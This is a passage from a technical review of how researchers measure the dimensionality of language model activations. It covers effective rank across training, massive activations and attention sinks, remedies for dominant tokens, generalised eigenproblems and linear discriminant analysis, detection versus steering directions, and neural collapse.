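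They also offer a possible mechanism, based on a linear model small enough to analyse. In this model, all three phases occurred only when some tokens were much more common than others and the activations had fewer dimensions than there were tokens to predict. Training first separates the common tokens, then spreads their representations apart, which raises the effective rank. The rare tokens separate last. By then no dimensions are free, and because each singular value grows at a rate proportional to its current size, most of the new information goes into directions that are already large. Removing either condition, or replacing the usual loss with squared error, eliminated the compression phase. Real language models meet both conditions, although they are far from linear.

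### Opposite shifts after pretraining

Li and colleagues tracked the effective rank of Tülu 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1, through three stages of further training to make it useful as an assistant. The effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, and direct preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour the better of two responses. The effective rank then fell steadily during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which reinforces answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

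On problems from a mathematics competition, the model after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning solved more than its predecessor when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. This suggests that reinforcement learning made good answers more frequent but reduced the range of approaches the model tried. The fall in effective rank fits this explanation, but all the evidence comes from one model that went through the training stages in one order.

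The evidence that higher rank makes fine-tuned models less robust is weaker. Li and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on a set of conversations. With later checkpoints, the loss on new conversations from the same set kept falling, while the loss on a different set levelled off or rose slightly. The later checkpoints had higher effective rank, but they also had more pretraining, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

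### Deleting the leading directions

In one experiment, Li and colleagues did intervene on the activations. They measured accuracy on SciQ after removing the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and again after keeping only those eigenvectors. The table gives accuracy in percent. SciQ questions have four options, so guessing scores 25.

| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
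|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 83.8 | 84.9 | 83.5 | 22.5 | 31.8 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 86.6 | 85.5 | 85.9 | 23.2 | 32.4 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 88.4 | 88.0 | 87.3 | 21.9 | 31.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 89.6 | 89.3 | 90.6 | 20.2 | 32.7 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 95.3 | 94.3 | 95.4 | 19.9 | 32.6 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 97.0 | 96.6 | 97.0 | 15.5 | 30.8 |

Removing the ten directions of greatest variance changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Keeping only those ten reduced every model's accuracy to below chance, and keeping the top fifty left it only slightly above chance. Accuracy on this task therefore depends on the many lower-variance directions and hardly at all on the top ten.

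The poor results with ten directions are less surprising given that ten is under one percent of the dimensions in any of these models, and that the models were not trained on such inputs. A comparison with ten random directions would show how much of the drop comes from keeping so few. The harmless removals are more informative. They cast doubt on the participation ratio in particular, because its value depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues, and here the model barely needed the corresponding directions.

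Other behaviours may depend more on the leading directions. Line breaks, for example, depended on the leading components of the character-counting curve. But those components came from activations averaged at each character count, and averaging removes most unrelated variation.

### How feed-forward layers use extra width

The MLP (feed-forward) layers of a transformer hold a large share of its parameters and usually have more hidden units than the residual stream has dimensions. Developers usually choose the width of these layers by rule of thumb. Jha and Reagen asked how many of the added dimensions a wider layer uses. They trained LLaMA-style models of about 70, 130 and 250 million parameters, with hidden layers one to eight times as wide as the residual stream, and computed the covariance of the hidden activations in every layer.

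| Model | Participation ratio, width ×1 | Participation ratio, width ×8 | Effective rank, width ×1 | Effective rank, width ×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 11 | 46 | 112 | 975 |
| 130M | 14 | 53 | 135 | 1,257 |
| 250M | 20 | 80 | 221 | 1,777 |

An eightfold increase in width multiplied the effective rank by eight or nine but the participation ratio by only about four. Jha and Reagen fitted each measure as proportional to width raised to a power β, so β = 1 means that doubling the width doubles the measure. β was 0.87 to 1.07 for effective rank and 0.41 to 0.60 for the participation ratio. They conclude that extra width mainly adds directions with little variance, while the number of dominant directions grows slowly.

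The values for effective rank are fairly secure, but those for the participation ratio are not. In the largest model, the participation ratio was 65 at double width, 23 at six times the width and 80 at eight times. The confidence intervals for two of the three β values include zero, which would mean no growth, and all three include one, which would mean growth in proportion to width. *NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, adds to the doubt. There, the participation ratio per hidden unit stayed nearly flat as width increased, whereas it fell clearly in the earlier study, even though both results come from models that normalise activations before each layer.

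Jha and Reagen suggest that widening the hidden layer brings diminishing returns beyond about 2.67 to 4 times the width of the residual stream, and that developers could prune low-variance directions. The deletion test is a reason to be cautious about pruning, because on SciQ the models depended on directions outside the top fifty. That test used the last layer's output rather than the hidden units of feed-forward layers, so the two results don't conflict directly, but low variance alone is not good evidence that a direction is useless.

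*NerVE* compares the spectrum before and after the nonlinear function, in models from 71 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Besides entropy and the participation ratio, it tracks how strongly variance concentrates in the largest eigenvalues and how much the two spectra differ. In the main experiments, the nonlinearity spread variance over more directions. For example, suppose two units take the values t and −t, where t is −2, −1, 1 or 2. All four points lie on one line, so the participation ratio is 1. Replacing negative values with zero gives (0, 2), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 0), which no longer lie on a line, and the participation ratio rises to about 1.2.

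The effect was much larger in GPT-2 models that Jha and Reagen trained without normalisation. With ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, the participation ratio rose by a factor of about 20 to 300 in the first two layers. With GELU, a smoother function, variance in the early layers stayed concentrated in a few directions. The GELU model also ended with a higher perplexity (a measure of prediction error derived from the loss) of 3.22, compared with 2.99 for the ReLU model.

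Jha and Reagen propose such measurements as a way to monitor training and choose between designs. During training runs at eight widths, entropy and participation ratio before the nonlinearity had correlations of −0.97 or stronger with validation loss. For seven kinds of GPT-2 model, they also correlated the final values of these measures with final perplexity across the eight widths. Of the 28 correlations, 23 were −0.82 or stronger, but two of those for ReLU-type models without normalisation were close to zero. Confounding could explain much of the correlation, because loss and these measures both tend to change steadily during training, and wider layers can spread variance over more dimensions and usually improve prediction.

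Their own results include a counterexample. One method of constraining the weights gave a participation ratio above 600 and a perplexity of 3.12, while another gave a ratio of about 200 and a lower perplexity of 3.00. The direction of the relationship also differs between studies. Jha and Reagen associate higher rank with better models, whereas Li and colleagues found that lower rank went with higher SciQ accuracy. The two groups measured different layers, and many of the *NerVE* models saw only one or two billion tokens, which may be too few to reach a compression phase.

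A collapsed spectrum can still be a useful warning. When Jha and Reagen moved the normalisation step to after each layer in their 250-million-parameter model, the wider versions put nearly all their variance into one or two directions within a few thousand steps. Their perplexity exceeded 1,400, compared with 27 for the narrowest version. Normalising the weights kept hundreds of directions active and reduced perplexity to about 25. The collapse may not have caused the failure, since unstable training could have produced both.

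### Early forecasts and the fitting window

Liu and colleagues tested whether a spectrum from early in training can predict how a run will turn out. They trained language models of 12, 36 and 48 layers, the largest with 3.57 billion parameters. They varied the batch size (the amount of data processed between updates) and tuned the step size for each one. Runs that reached the same loss with different batch sizes had clearly different activation spectra. Repeating one configuration with two more random seeds gave nearly identical spectra, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the difference.

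The power-law exponent fitted to the tail of the spectrum also predicted efficiency. Runs with a flatter tail early in training tended to need fewer tokens to reach the target loss. Within each family of models, the average rank correlation between the exponent and the number of tokens was 0.97 for 12-layer models and 0.95 for larger ones. However, each family has only four to six batch sizes, and a random ordering of four matches the true one once in 24 attempts on average. In a family where the number of tokens rises with batch size, batch size alone would give the same forecast.

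The result also depends on which eigenvalues enter the fit. A real spectrum is rarely an exact power law, so its steepness changes with rank. Suppose the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to (k + 100)⁻². The exponent measured between the two ends of a range is then 1.17 for ranks 100 to 200, 1.47 for ranks 200 to 400 and 1.70 for ranks 400 to 800.

Liu and colleagues use these three windows for their 12-, 36- and 48-layer models respectively. They reason that larger models learn more features, so the tail of features still to be learned begins at a higher rank. This is plausible, but differences in the exponent between model sizes then partly reflect the choice of window. Within the 12-layer models, windows closer to the top of the spectrum gave less consistent predictions. The best window usually gave its strongest correlation about 20 percent of the way through training, and in some families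 the correlation was strongly negative before that. In the 36-layer models, early and middle layers gave weak or contradictory predictions, and the last layer worked best. Liu and colleagues have no automatic rule for finding where the tail begins, so anyone applying the method to a new kind of model would have to calibrate it first.

### Does effective rank predict performance?

The broadest test of this idea had mostly negative results. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models with 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They varied the amount of data, batch size, step size and its schedule, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. They mainly measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which consists of weights rather than activations, but they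 also computed the effective rank of the last layer's activations at the last token, as Li and colleagues did.

Their formula uses shares of the singular values instead of shares of the eigenvalues. Because the eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the singular values, this gives more weight to directions with small eigenvalues. For the earlier eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1, it gives about 2.6 instead of 1.9, so their results are not directly comparable with RankMe as Li and colleagues define it.

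Models with a higher unembedding rank usually had a lower loss (rank correlation −0.70), while models with a higher activation rank usually had a higher loss (0.77). Correcting for model size and data with a standard scaling law preserved most of both correlations. But when Kulkarni and colleagues controlled for all the training settings, the correlations shrank to −0.13 for the unembedding and −0.12 for activations. Adding either measure to a prediction based on model size, data and compute explained less than an additional one percent of the variance in loss. Results were similar on unfamiliar text and for most tests of fine-tuning.

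The unembedding rank fails as a predictor of performance. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, the rank ranged from 40 to 80 percent of its maximum. Larger batches consistently raised the rank, while the loss first improved and then got worse. Weak weight decay lowered the rank, yet the smallest models performed best with weak weight decay. Training settings can therefore move rank and performance in the same direction or in opposite ones. The rank of the activations varied much less across the 108 models, which also limits its value as a predictor.

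Kulkarni and colleagues also re-examined why the loss of small Pythia models gets worse late in training, which earlier researchers blamed on the falling rank of the unembedding matrix. An OLMo-style model with 14 million parameters and nearly the same configuration showed neither the worsening loss nor the falling rank. When the team trained it on less data with smaller batches, its rank fell substantially but its loss did not get worse, so low rank alone does not explain the deterioration. Low rank was a better guide to the effects of compression to lower numerical precision, which reduced accuracy most in the models with the most collapsed unembedding matrices.

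These models are far smaller than most of those that Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues studied. The comparison also differs because Kulkarni and colleagues compare finished models that differ in many settings. They recommend using such measures only to compare models with matched settings, and alongside direct tests of performance. Liu and colleagues come close to matching settings by comparing batch sizes within one model family, which may be why their forecasts work better.

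## How a few extreme tokens can dominate a decomposition

In many language models, a few tokens in every text have activations thousands of times larger than the rest. PCA works with squared values, so one such token, a single row of the activation matrix, can supply nearly all the variance and make a layer look one-dimensional. Li and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using only the last token of each text at the last layer, but it remains in measurements that include every token at a middle layer.

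### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as one with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median at its layer. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. A short text produced about 40,000 activations in that layer. At most four were massive, and they occurred in the same two units, at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Massive activations appear abruptly at layer 2 of this model, stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32, and then fade. In LLaMA2-13B only the first token has them, while in Mixtral-8x7B some commas and words such as "and" and "of" have them too.

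The values of massive activations hardly depend on the text. Across 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero at layer 2, the model could no longer predict text, and its average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69 to 37 percent. Setting them to their averages changed almost nothing. The model therefore depends on these values but uses them like a bias term, a constant added regardless of the input. The tokens with massive activations also tend to be attention sinks, which receive most of the attention from later tokens.

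### Why one token can set the largest singular value

Let x₀ be the extreme token's row in the uncentred matrix X, and x₁, x₂, … the other rows. M is the squared length of x₀, R is the sum of the other rows' squared lengths, and θᵢ is the angle between x₀ and xᵢ. The alignment of the other rows with x₀ is

α = (1/R) Σ ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ,

which is 0 if they are all perpendicular to x₀ and 1 if they all lie along it. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that the largest singular value satisfies

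σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

The proof uses the fact that σ₁² is the largest value of ‖Xv‖² over unit vectors v, so any unit vector gives a lower bound on σ₁². For v = x₀/‖x₀‖, the score of x₀ is its own length, which contributes M to ‖Xv‖². The scores of the other rows are ‖xᵢ‖ cos θᵢ, and their squares add up to αR, so σ₁² is at least M + αR. The squared singular values add up to M + R, so the first direction accounts for at least (M + αR)/(M + R) of the total.

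Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens. The first token's activation vector has length 1,000, and the other 999 vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to it. Then M is 1,000,000, R is 999 and α is 0, so the first token accounts for 99.9 percent of the total squared length. The entropy-based effective rank is 1.015 if the other 999 vectors are also perpendicular to each other, and 1.008 if they are identical. Without the first token, it would be 999 in the first case and 1 in the second.

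Centring hardly helps, because one row among 1,000 moves the mean only a thousandth of the way towards x₀. The effect weakens if the first token is less extreme. That token would account for 91 percent of the total if it were 100 times as long as the others, and 47 percent if it were 30 times as long.

### The entropy drop in the middle layers

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran six models, the smallest with 410 million parameters, on about 7,500 mathematics word problems. At every layer they measured the length of the first token's activation vector, the entropy of the activations' squared singular values, and the share of attention heads with an attention sink, meaning that they gave the first token at least 30 percent of their attention on average. In most models the first token's vector became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer within the first few layers, and the entropy fell at the same point.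 In Pythia 410M this happened at layer 5 regardless of the text. Across models, layer-to-layer changes in length and entropy had a correlation of −0.9, and length and attention sinks had a correlation of 0.58. Gemma 7B reached the same imbalance by shrinking the other tokens' vectors.

In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the theoretical bounds nearly matched the measured values. Models with 70 to 120 billion parameters showed a similar pattern, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested those on only one prompt.

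The researchers then removed the first layer's MLP output at the first token in Llama 3 8B. The length of that token's activation vector stayed within a factor of two of the others, the attention sinks disappeared, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In models that build up the massive activation in stages, they had to remove the MLP output at several layers to restore the entropy fully. In some cases the sinks survived even though the entropy recovered.

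The size of the recovery depends on the unit. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give these values in bits, but label the entropy in similar plots as normalised, which usually means divided by its maximum. The effective rank is only 1.4 if 0.45 is in bits, but about 11 if it is a fraction of the maximum for a 200-token text.

### Compression of meaning or the effect of one token

Before this work, *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) had interpreted the drop as information filtering, in which the middle layers discard detail and keep what matters. It found that entropy fell sharply after the step that adds a layer's output to the residual stream, but only mildly in the outputs themselves. A single extreme token would produce the same pattern, because its large values stay in the stream. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that middle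 layers typically add values to the affected units that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations already there.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trace the drop to one token but still think the compression has a function. In their account, early layers mix information between tokens. The massive activation then creates attention sinks that limit further mixing, while the middle layers process a compressed representation. In the last layers, the tokens' activation vectors become more equal in length and the model refines its prediction. They note that text-embedding tasks, such as retrieval and classification, worked best with activations from 25 to 75 percent of the way through the model, while next-token prediction kept improving to the end.

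This match in depth is weak evidence that compression helps, because massive activations are present in most layers. In LLaMA2-7B, a task whose performance peaked anywhere between layers 2 and 30 would match. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that embeddings do not perform best in the layers where entropy is lowest. And the bound does not limit how varied the ordinary tokens are, as the example with ranks of 999 and 1 shows.

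Another measure, intrinsic dimension, suggests that the middle layers expand. It is roughly the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface where the activations lie. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) found that it peaked in intermediate layers. The peak was much smaller for random text and absent in untrained models, so it probably reflects something learned about language. Activations can have both low entropy across all tokens and high intrinsic dimension if one token dominates the variance.

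*Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) treats the entropy drop as a collapse in the model's capacity to represent information, and reports that a model with narrower middle layers avoids the drop. Entropy alone cannot show whether this happens because the ordinary tokens use more directions or only because the first token is less extreme.

The ablation makes one token the more likely explanation for most of the drop in this measure, but the ordinary tokens may also have been compressed somewhat. The ablation can't rule this out because removing the massive activation also removed the attention sinks, which changed what later layers computed. A cleaner test would leave the model unchanged and omit the token only from the calculation. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (Roger, Legate and colleagues, 2026) omitted the first position when measuring Qwen3-0.6B, whose residual stream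 has 1,024 dimensions. On Wikipedia text, the effective rank averaged about 165 over the model's 28 layers. This is far above one, though an average over layers can hide a dip in the middle layers.

### Where massive activations originate

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations to the MLPs of one or two early layers. These MLPs multiply two linear functions of their input h, one of which first passes through a nonlinear gate. If the gate leaves its input nearly unchanged, the output in unit k is a quadratic form, hᵀSₖh, where Sₖ is a symmetric matrix built from the weights. In the affected units, one eigenvalue λₖ of Sₖ is far larger than the rest, so the output is approximately

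λₖ(s·h)²,

where s is the corresponding eigenvector. The affected units share nearly the same s, so an input that points along it makes them all extreme at once.

The first token reliably points in that direction because it can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. In seven models, at least 98 percent of vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed first. One or a few layers near the end of the model cancel these activations by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

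Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that the assumption about the gate held approximately in only one of the six models they examined. They identified a simpler trigger, a single input unit whose position is fixed for each model. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this unit had a value of 8.8 at the first token of one sample, while every other unit there was below 2 in magnitude. When they fed random vectors to the MLP, moving the largest value into the trigger unit produced massive activations, but moving it into either of two other units did not. They also predict that the output grows with the square of the trigger, so the disagreement is mainly about the gate and what triggers it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, add that the normalisation step just before the MLP also amplifies the first token.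 Once the massive activation has formed, the token's direction is almost the same across inputs and later layers.

Models can do without such extreme values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that an extra normalisation step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. Perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8, and attention sinks were about as common. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that massive activations and sinks together prevent attention from mixing tokens too much, but even if they do, it doesn't follow that models need this particular mechanism.

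*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) presents evidence from training that the optimiser, rather than the architecture, causes extreme values to line up with individual units. This agrees with the earlier suspicion that Adam gives the residual stream its preferred axes. The placement of normalisation, by contrast, affects how large the extreme values become.

### Dominant images in vision networks

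Researchers had already found a similar problem in image classifiers. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) compared every pair of layers within ResNets, a family of image networks. They used CKA, a similarity score that gives more weight to high-variance directions. In wide or deep networks, the map of scores contained a large block of consecutive layers that were all similar to one another. One principal component explained most of the variance in these layers and was nearly the same in all of them. Removing that component almost eliminated the block.

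*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), a follow-up by the same researchers, traced the component to a small group of images with very large activations. In one training run these images had blue backgrounds, and in another run of the same architecture they had white ones. In the first network, plain blue images produced even larger activations, but plain white ones did not. Leaving out the 10 percent of images with the highest scores on the component removed the block in all three runs examined, and in one run leaving out the top 1 percent was enough.

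Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty that applied whenever the first component explained more than 20 percent of a layer's variance. The block disappeared and accuracy did not fall, so a dominant component, like massive activations, was not necessary for good performance. The two cases differ, though, because background colour is a real property of the images, whereas the first token becomes extreme almost regardless of which word it is.

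### What each remedy discards

All the usual remedies change the copy of the activations that researchers analyse. The massive activations should stay in the running model, because setting them to zero there ruins its predictions.

Roger and colleagues dropped the first token, which removes only one row per text, and that row hardly varies from text to text. This is enough for LLaMA2-13B or GPT-2. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break would remain and could dominate in the same way, so it is safer to drop every row with an unusually large norm.

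Dropping the extreme tokens' rows may not remove their influence from a table of attention outputs, because each remaining token's output is a weighted average that can include a sink's vector. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) derives a rank-one term that a heavily attended token adds to the covariance between token positions. The derivation assumes that the vectors being averaged vary equally in every direction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note that sinks often contribute vectors close to zero, which would make the effect smaller.

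Scaling each token to length one keeps every row and reduces the first token's share in the example from 99.9 to 0.1 percent, but it discards differences in length, which can be informative. In the weekday activations that Engels and colleagues studied, for instance, the first component measured how strongly a group of features was active.

The rows should be scaled before they are centred. In the example, the mean of the 1,000 rows has a length of about 1 along x₀, about the same as the length of an ordinary token. Subtracting the mean first would give every ordinary row a component of that length along x₀, and half of each row's squared length would still lie along x₀ after scaling.

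Scaling does not guarantee an even spectrum either. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that, after normalisation, other tokens point increasingly towards the sink token in deeper layers, which raises α. If every row had length one and a cosine of 0.5 with the first row, α would be 0.25 and one direction would still hold at least 25 percent of the total. Centring after scaling removes the component that all tokens share.

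Removing outlier units deletes columns instead of rows. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) examines how a few such units can distort cosine similarity between activations. Deleting these units also discards their values at ordinary tokens, and it works only if the extreme values lie along individual axes. Researchers can also easily pick the wrong columns. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 units in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B that were large at many tokens, but none of them held the massive activations. Even removing the right columns may not be enough, since the fifth-largest activation in their LLaMA2-7B example was 157, nearly 800 times the median.

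Robust covariance estimators limit the influence of extreme values without requiring researchers to know in advance which tokens or units are extreme. A typical method estimates the mean and covariance, gives less weight to rows far from the centre, and repeats until the estimate settles. Measuring distance relative to the covariance requires either more rows than units or regularisation, because otherwise the covariance matrix has no inverse. The method gives less weight to rare but meaningful inputs as well as artefacts. In the ResNets, it could suppress the images with a shared background colour, even though the network had learned to respond to that colour.

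## Generalised eigenproblems that set one covariance matrix against another

A second dataset can help discount variance unrelated to the question, such as variance due to the topic of the texts or a few extreme tokens. Suppose A is the covariance matrix of the activations a researcher wants to study, and B is that of background activations, such as those on unrelated texts. Directions with much more variance in A than in B are then better candidates than directions with high variance in both.

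### From a ratio to an eigenproblem

Along a direction v, the two datasets have variances vᵀAv and vᵀBv. Their ratio,

R(v) = vᵀAv / vᵀBv,

is the generalised Rayleigh quotient. The ordinary Rayleigh quotient has vᵀv in the denominator, and PCA maximises it. At the direction with the largest ratio, the derivative with respect to v is zero:

2Av / (vᵀBv) − 2(vᵀAv)Bv / (vᵀBv)² = 0.

Multiplying by vᵀBv / 2 gives Av = R(v)Bv. Writing λ for the ratio gives the generalised eigenproblem,

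Av = λBv,

so the eigenvalue of each solution is the ratio of its two variances. The derivation assumes that the background has some variance in every direction, since otherwise the denominator could be zero.

Whitening turns this into an ordinary eigenproblem. To whiten the background, researchers multiply its centred activations by B^(−1/2), the matrix that has the same eigenvectors as B but 1/√b in place of each eigenvalue b. The background then has variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. Substituting v = B^(−1/2)w into the ratio gives

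wᵀMw / wᵀw, where M = B^(−1/2)AB^(−1/2).

M is the covariance matrix of the data of interest after multiplication by B^(−1/2), so finding its eigenvectors is PCA on the transformed data. Multiplying each eigenvector by B^(−1/2) returns it to the original coordinates and gives a solution to the generalised problem, as Ge, Jin and colleagues (2016) explain in *Efficient Algorithms for Large-scale Generalized Eigenvector Computation and Canonical Correlation Analysis*.

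Any two eigenvectors of M are perpendicular, so wᵢᵀwⱼ = 0. In the original coordinates this becomes vᵢᵀBvⱼ = 0, which means the scores along vᵢ and vⱼ are uncorrelated in the background. They are also uncorrelated in the data of interest, because vᵢᵀAvⱼ = λⱼvᵢᵀBvⱼ. But vᵢ and vⱼ need not be perpendicular. For example, if A has rows (3, 3) and (3, 4) and B has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), the solutions are (1, 0), with a ratio of 3, and (1, −1), with a ratio of 1, and the angle between them is 45 degrees.

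*The Symmetric Generalized Eigenvalue Problem as a Nash Equilibrium* (Gemp, Chen and McWilliams, 2022) advises against multiplying both sides by B⁻¹ and solving B⁻¹Av = λv, because inverting a large B takes a lot of computation. B⁻¹A is also generally not symmetric, so its form doesn't show that the eigenvalues are real and the solutions orthogonal with respect to B. The paper lists familiar methods as special cases, including PCA, where B is the identity, and canonical correlation analysis, the subject of the next section, where A holds the covariances between two sets of activations and B holds the covariances within each set.

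Unlike the results of PCA, the ratios do not depend on how each unit is scaled. Tripling one unit's values in both datasets, or applying any other invertible linear change of coordinates to both, leaves every λ the same.

### Ratio and difference in a small example

Suppose A and B are the diagonal matrices diag(10, 4) and diag(10, 1). The table compares four ways to choose a direction.

| Criterion | Value on first axis | Value on second axis | Direction chosen |
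|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in A (PCA) | 10 | 4 | First axis |
| Ratio of A to B | 1 | 4 | Second axis |
| A − rB with r = 1 | 0 | 3 | Second axis |
| A − rB with r = 0.5 | 5 | 3.5 | First axis |

PCA on A picks the first axis, although the background varies just as much along it. The generalised problem picks the second axis, where the data of interest have four times the background's variance. Subtracting rB from A also reduces the background's influence, but this method picks the first axis when r is below 2/3 and the second when r is above it.

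### Linear discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which goes back to Ronald Fisher in 1936, applies the ratio to labelled data. With C_between and C_within as defined earlier, it solves

C_between v = λ C_within v,

so its leading direction separates the class averages as much as possible relative to the scatter within classes. With g classes, at most g − 1 eigenvalues are above zero.

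With two classes, C_between is a multiple of δδᵀ, where δ is the difference between the class means. The left side is then a multiple of δ whatever v is, because δᵀv is a single number. C_within v must therefore also be a multiple of δ, which gives

v ∝ C_within⁻¹δ.

*FisherDistill* (2026) derives the same formula to compare the features of real samples with those of generated ones.

Suppose two equally common classes have means that differ by δ = (2, 1), and a within-class variance of 4 on the first axis and 0.25 on the second. Dividing each coordinate of δ by the variance on that axis gives the discriminant direction, (0.5, 4), which lies close to the second axis even though the means are further apart on the first. If both classes are Gaussian, a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other 94 percent of the time along the discriminant, but only 81 percent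 of the time along δ. This probability is the AUROC, a common measure of detection for which 50 percent is chance.

Researchers have used LDA to locate concepts in language models. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) sampled 4,000 activations per language from a multilingual model and treated each language as a class. Languages clustered loosely by family along the leading directions. Directions computed at layer 8 arranged the languages in nearly the same way in layers 5 to 9, so the information about language changed little over these layers. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) uses C_within⁻¹δ to steer a model's reasoning from fallacy towards truth.

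### A background matrix with no inverse

Researchers often have fewer labelled examples than the residual stream has coordinates. The estimated C_within then has zero variance in some directions, so it has no inverse. Along such a direction, all training examples of a class have the same score, so if the class means differ, the ratio is infinite and the classes look perfectly separated. This generally happens even when a researcher assigns the labels at random, so perfect separation of the training examples is not evidence that the direction represents the concept.

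The ratio is already unreliable when the variance in B is close to zero. If the earlier example had a third axis with a variance of 0.01 in A and 0.001 in B, its ratio would be 10, the highest of the three, although it would hold less than 0.1 percent of the variance in A. An error of 0.001 in its variance in B could halve the ratio or make it infinite. Small eigenvalues of B also slow the computation, because the running time of Ge and colleagues' iterative method grows with the square root of B's condition number (its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest).

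The usual remedy is ridge regularisation, which replaces B with B + γI, where I is the identity matrix. This raises every eigenvalue of B by γ and makes the matrix invertible. With γ = 0.1, the ratio on the third axis falls from 10 to 0.1, while the ratio on the second falls only from 4 to 3.6, so the second axis again has the largest ratio.

Too large a γ removes the benefit of the background. As γ grows, B + γI becomes nearly proportional to the identity, and the solutions approach the principal components of A. In the example, the leading direction switches back to the first axis once γ exceeds 5. Ridge regularisation also makes the result depend on the scale of the units again, because it adds γ to every unit's variance in B.

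For two classes, the regularised direction is (C_within + γI)⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference of means. A small γ gives the discriminant if C_within has an inverse, and a very large γ gives the direction of δ. In the LDA example, increasing γ moves the direction from (1, 8) through about (1, 1.3) at γ = 2.1 to (1, 0.5).

### Detection and steering along one family

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used this family to test whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the best for steering. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. At a layer slightly before the middle of each model, they recorded the last token's activation for true and false answers to a set of questions, and for positive and negative reviews. They then computed directions for 13 values of γ, plus δ itself.

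They expressed γ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate. The value of τ was about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma, so without this scaling, a γ of 1 would dominate the covariance in Llama and have almost no effect in Gemma.

To compare steering fairly across directions, they set each direction's strength so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. Otherwise, a direction could appear to steer better just because it disturbed the model more.

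Detection was best near γ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for δ. Steering was best much closer to δ, with γ between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the direction at γ = τ had 21 to 64 percent of the steering effect of δ. Repeating the comparison at ten depths showed the same separation in 59 of 60 combinations.

It is less clear whether an intermediate direction can steer better than δ. For sentiment, the best intermediate direction had a 27 to 56 percent larger effect than δ on new data. When Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for detection and steering, this advantage shrank in Qwen and disappeared in the other two models.

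The algebra suggests why the two tasks favour different directions. Multiplying the discriminant by the full covariance matrix C gives a multiple of δ:

C C_within⁻¹δ ∝ δ.

So when an input's score on the discriminant rises, its activation shifts on average along δ. The discriminant measures the concept well because it gives little weight to noisy coordinates, but activations don't usually move along it when the concept changes. In the LDA example, steering along (0.5, 4) would push activations mainly along the axis on which they vary least.

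*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) argues that the discriminant and the difference of means are strongly correlated if within-class scatter is not too uneven, and that regularisation brings them closer. The gap in AUROC suggests that the scatter is very uneven in these three models, so it is worth testing the difference of means as well when steering with a discriminant.

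### Neural collapse

Within-class variance can also vanish because of what the network has learned, however large the sample. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this pattern in 2020 and named it neural collapse. When an image classifier continues training long after it classifies every training image correctly, its last-layer activations for each class shrink towards the class mean, and the means become equally far apart. A common measure of the shrinkage is

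tr(C_within C_between⁺) / g,

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix only within the directions where it is nonzero. The measure approaches zero as the classes collapse.

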